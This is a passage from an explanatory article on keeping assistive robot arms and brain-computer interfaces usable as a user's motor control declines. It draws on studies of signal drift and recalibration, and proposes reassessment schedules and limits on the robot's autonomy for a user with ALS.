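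That is good evidence that personal models work over a few days for people with mild to moderate impairment. Fatigue was still a problem. One participant with ALS was too tired for some of the tasks, and in a home trial, the support another participant received weakened after fatigue, although a tired arm might need more support.

Muscle signals drifted faster in Yang and colleagues' study, in which a man with a C5 injury controlled a mobile robot at home for 12 days through sensor sleeves on his paralyzed forearms. The researchers retrained the software a median of twice a day, mostly because a sleeve had shifted. Adding data from earlier days had mixed results and made accuracy worse for the right hand. His time to fetch a drink without automatic help still fell by about 33 seconds a day, so a user can get better at operating a robot while the input signals keep changing.

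The longest-running measurements come from brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 73 sessions over five years with one participant who moved a cursor through implanted electrodes. The researchers measured bias, an unwanted pull on the cursor, as a fraction of his strongest deliberate push. Bias averaged 0.24 on new data from the same day. When one to two weeks separated training from use, the median was about 0.79, which the researchers consider high enough to make control almost impossible.

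Software can remove a constant bias by recalculating the average signal. But the link between brain signals and directions also changed, which required retraining. Wilson and colleagues' software retrains without interrupting the participant. It uses the cursor's path to infer which target he was probably aiming for, then retrains on those guesses, giving more weight to confident ones. This kept the cursor usable for a month without calibration tasks. In two-month simulations, a method that aligned new signals with old ones accumulated errors until it failed.

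Dana's software could learn from her presses in a similar way. If she presses left, then right twice, and then accepts the straw's position, the left press was probably a slip. If she can no longer clearly accept a position, the software can't reliably work out which presses were slips, and it could train on its own mistakes. The presses she makes on request would reveal such errors.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used implanted electrodes to speak through a computer and control a cursor. Over 19 months, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. The speech software kept training in the background on sentences from the current day and three random earlier days. It set aside about a third of the new sentences for testing and kept an update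 only if the test results improved.

He also switched from trying to speak aloud to moving his face silently, which took less effort. His speed rose from about 30 to over 50 words a minute. In separate tests with known sentences, accuracy was over 99% when he spoke aloud and 96.5% when he spoke silently. Someone who looked only at accuracy might have mistaken the switch for a decline in his ability.

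A user's control signal doesn't always get worse as their body declines. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* (Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person's speech brain-computer interface performed stably over 25 months, though a slow disease may be the easiest case. Implanted electrodes also bypass the muscles used to press the pads of a head array, so these results are little help in predicting how long a head array will work for someone with ALS.

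Home trials of research robot arms have been much shorter. The man in the Washington trial used the feeding arm for five days, and the earlier home deployments that Yang and colleagues cite also lasted days. None of them tested whether a learned policy can stay fitted to a user whose abilities decline over months.

### Reassessment, planned in advance

The following schedule for Dana is a proposal, and a user with ALS would probably need the monthly steps more often.

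1. While her speech is good, she records her preferences, with the reasons for them and videos of approaches she likes. She also says who may interpret for her, and what the arm should do if nobody can tell what she wants.
2. Once a week, with the arm parked, she makes 20 presses on request and says "stop" several times.
3. Once a month, the therapist measures her head movement, watches her posture, and asks her to choose again between a few tested settings.
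4. After a hospital stay, a new drug or a new cushion, an aide repeats the relevant checks before Dana uses the arm alone.
5. If a check gets worse three times in a row, the therapist starts planning a change of input device.

Recordings of her voice could also be used later to create a synthetic version of it. The man in Card and colleagues' study could have his sentences read aloud in a synthetic version of his voice from before ALS.

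The robot should default to Dana's recorded preferences when she can't answer, but they shouldn't override what she wants now. She might say today that she would hate to have the arm wipe her face, but feel differently once the alternative is waiting for an aide. Any refusal she can still give should take priority over an earlier recorded preference. Each preference therefore needs a date, and she should review them while that is still easy for her.

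The user should start switching to a new device while the old one still works, though a simpler command set may postpone the switch. Yang and colleagues aimed for at least 85% accuracy on each gesture, and when their user's right hand fell short, they cut its gestures from five to three. Dana could use her pads only for "yes", "no" and "stop". If she later moves to an eye tracker, she could look at an option and press a pad for the same choice, so that each press labels a training example for the eye tracker. Both devices should be able to stop the arm during the changeover. The software also has to start a new model of her errors, because her errors with the pads don't predict her errors with the eye tracker.

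Earlier test results need expiry dates, since many of them assume something about her body. The intervals here are examples.

| Earlier result | What it assumes | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| a head turn stops the arm | she can turn well past 20 degrees | after three months, or when she can't reach 25 degrees |
| a pad press stops the arm | she can reach and press a pad quickly | after a month, or after one failed stop check |
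| the straw reaches her mouth comfortably | her usual posture and cushion | after six months, or when either changes |
| she can drink safely through a straw | her present swallowing | on the therapist's date, or after choking |
| the arm can lift the tumbler | nothing about her body | when the policy, gripper or tumbler changes |

An expired test result shouldn't leave her without water at 10:00. The system can warn her and the aide a week before the result expires. If nobody repeats the test in time, the arm can still bring things to her tray, but it should approach her face only when somebody is there.

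### Whether a weaker user needs a more independent robot

As a user's control declines, a designer can have the robot do more by itself, because each command takes the user more effort and is more likely to go wrong. If Dana had to steer every movement, she might go without a drink until the next aide came. A robot that needs only one "yes" would leave her more independent.

But Nejati Javaremi and Argall cite a study in which wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries wanted to keep as much control as possible. A more independent robot also makes more decisions that she might want to reject, while rejecting them is getting harder. For someone who is recovering, too much help may take away useful practice. The review *Decision-centered wearable biosensors for personalized rehabilitation* describes matching support to a person's current performance so that they keep contributing their own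 effort. The argument for preserving practice is weaker for ALS, where practice can't be expected to restore lost strength.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the robot takes over deciding how to move while the user still decides whether and when it moves. In Yang and colleagues' system, software plans the robot's route between rooms, but the robot follows it only while the user keeps giving a command, and the user can override the plan by steering the other way. Dana could similarly hold a side pad to bring the straw closer and let go to stop it. If her neck gave out, the arm would stop. A spasm could keep the pad pressed, so the arm would still need the safety filter and a time limit. Holding a pad for ten seconds may also eventually tire her too much.

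She might then prefer to give one signal and let the arm do the rest. That is reasonable as long as she can reliably stop it. The change should go through the same approvals as other changes to how the arm moves near her face. Once she can't reliably stop the arm, giving it more autonomy makes her less safe, even if it succeeds more often. Someone should then be with her whenever it comes near her face. That would reduce her independence when she has little left, so her therapist should look early for something she can use alone, such as a drinking tube.
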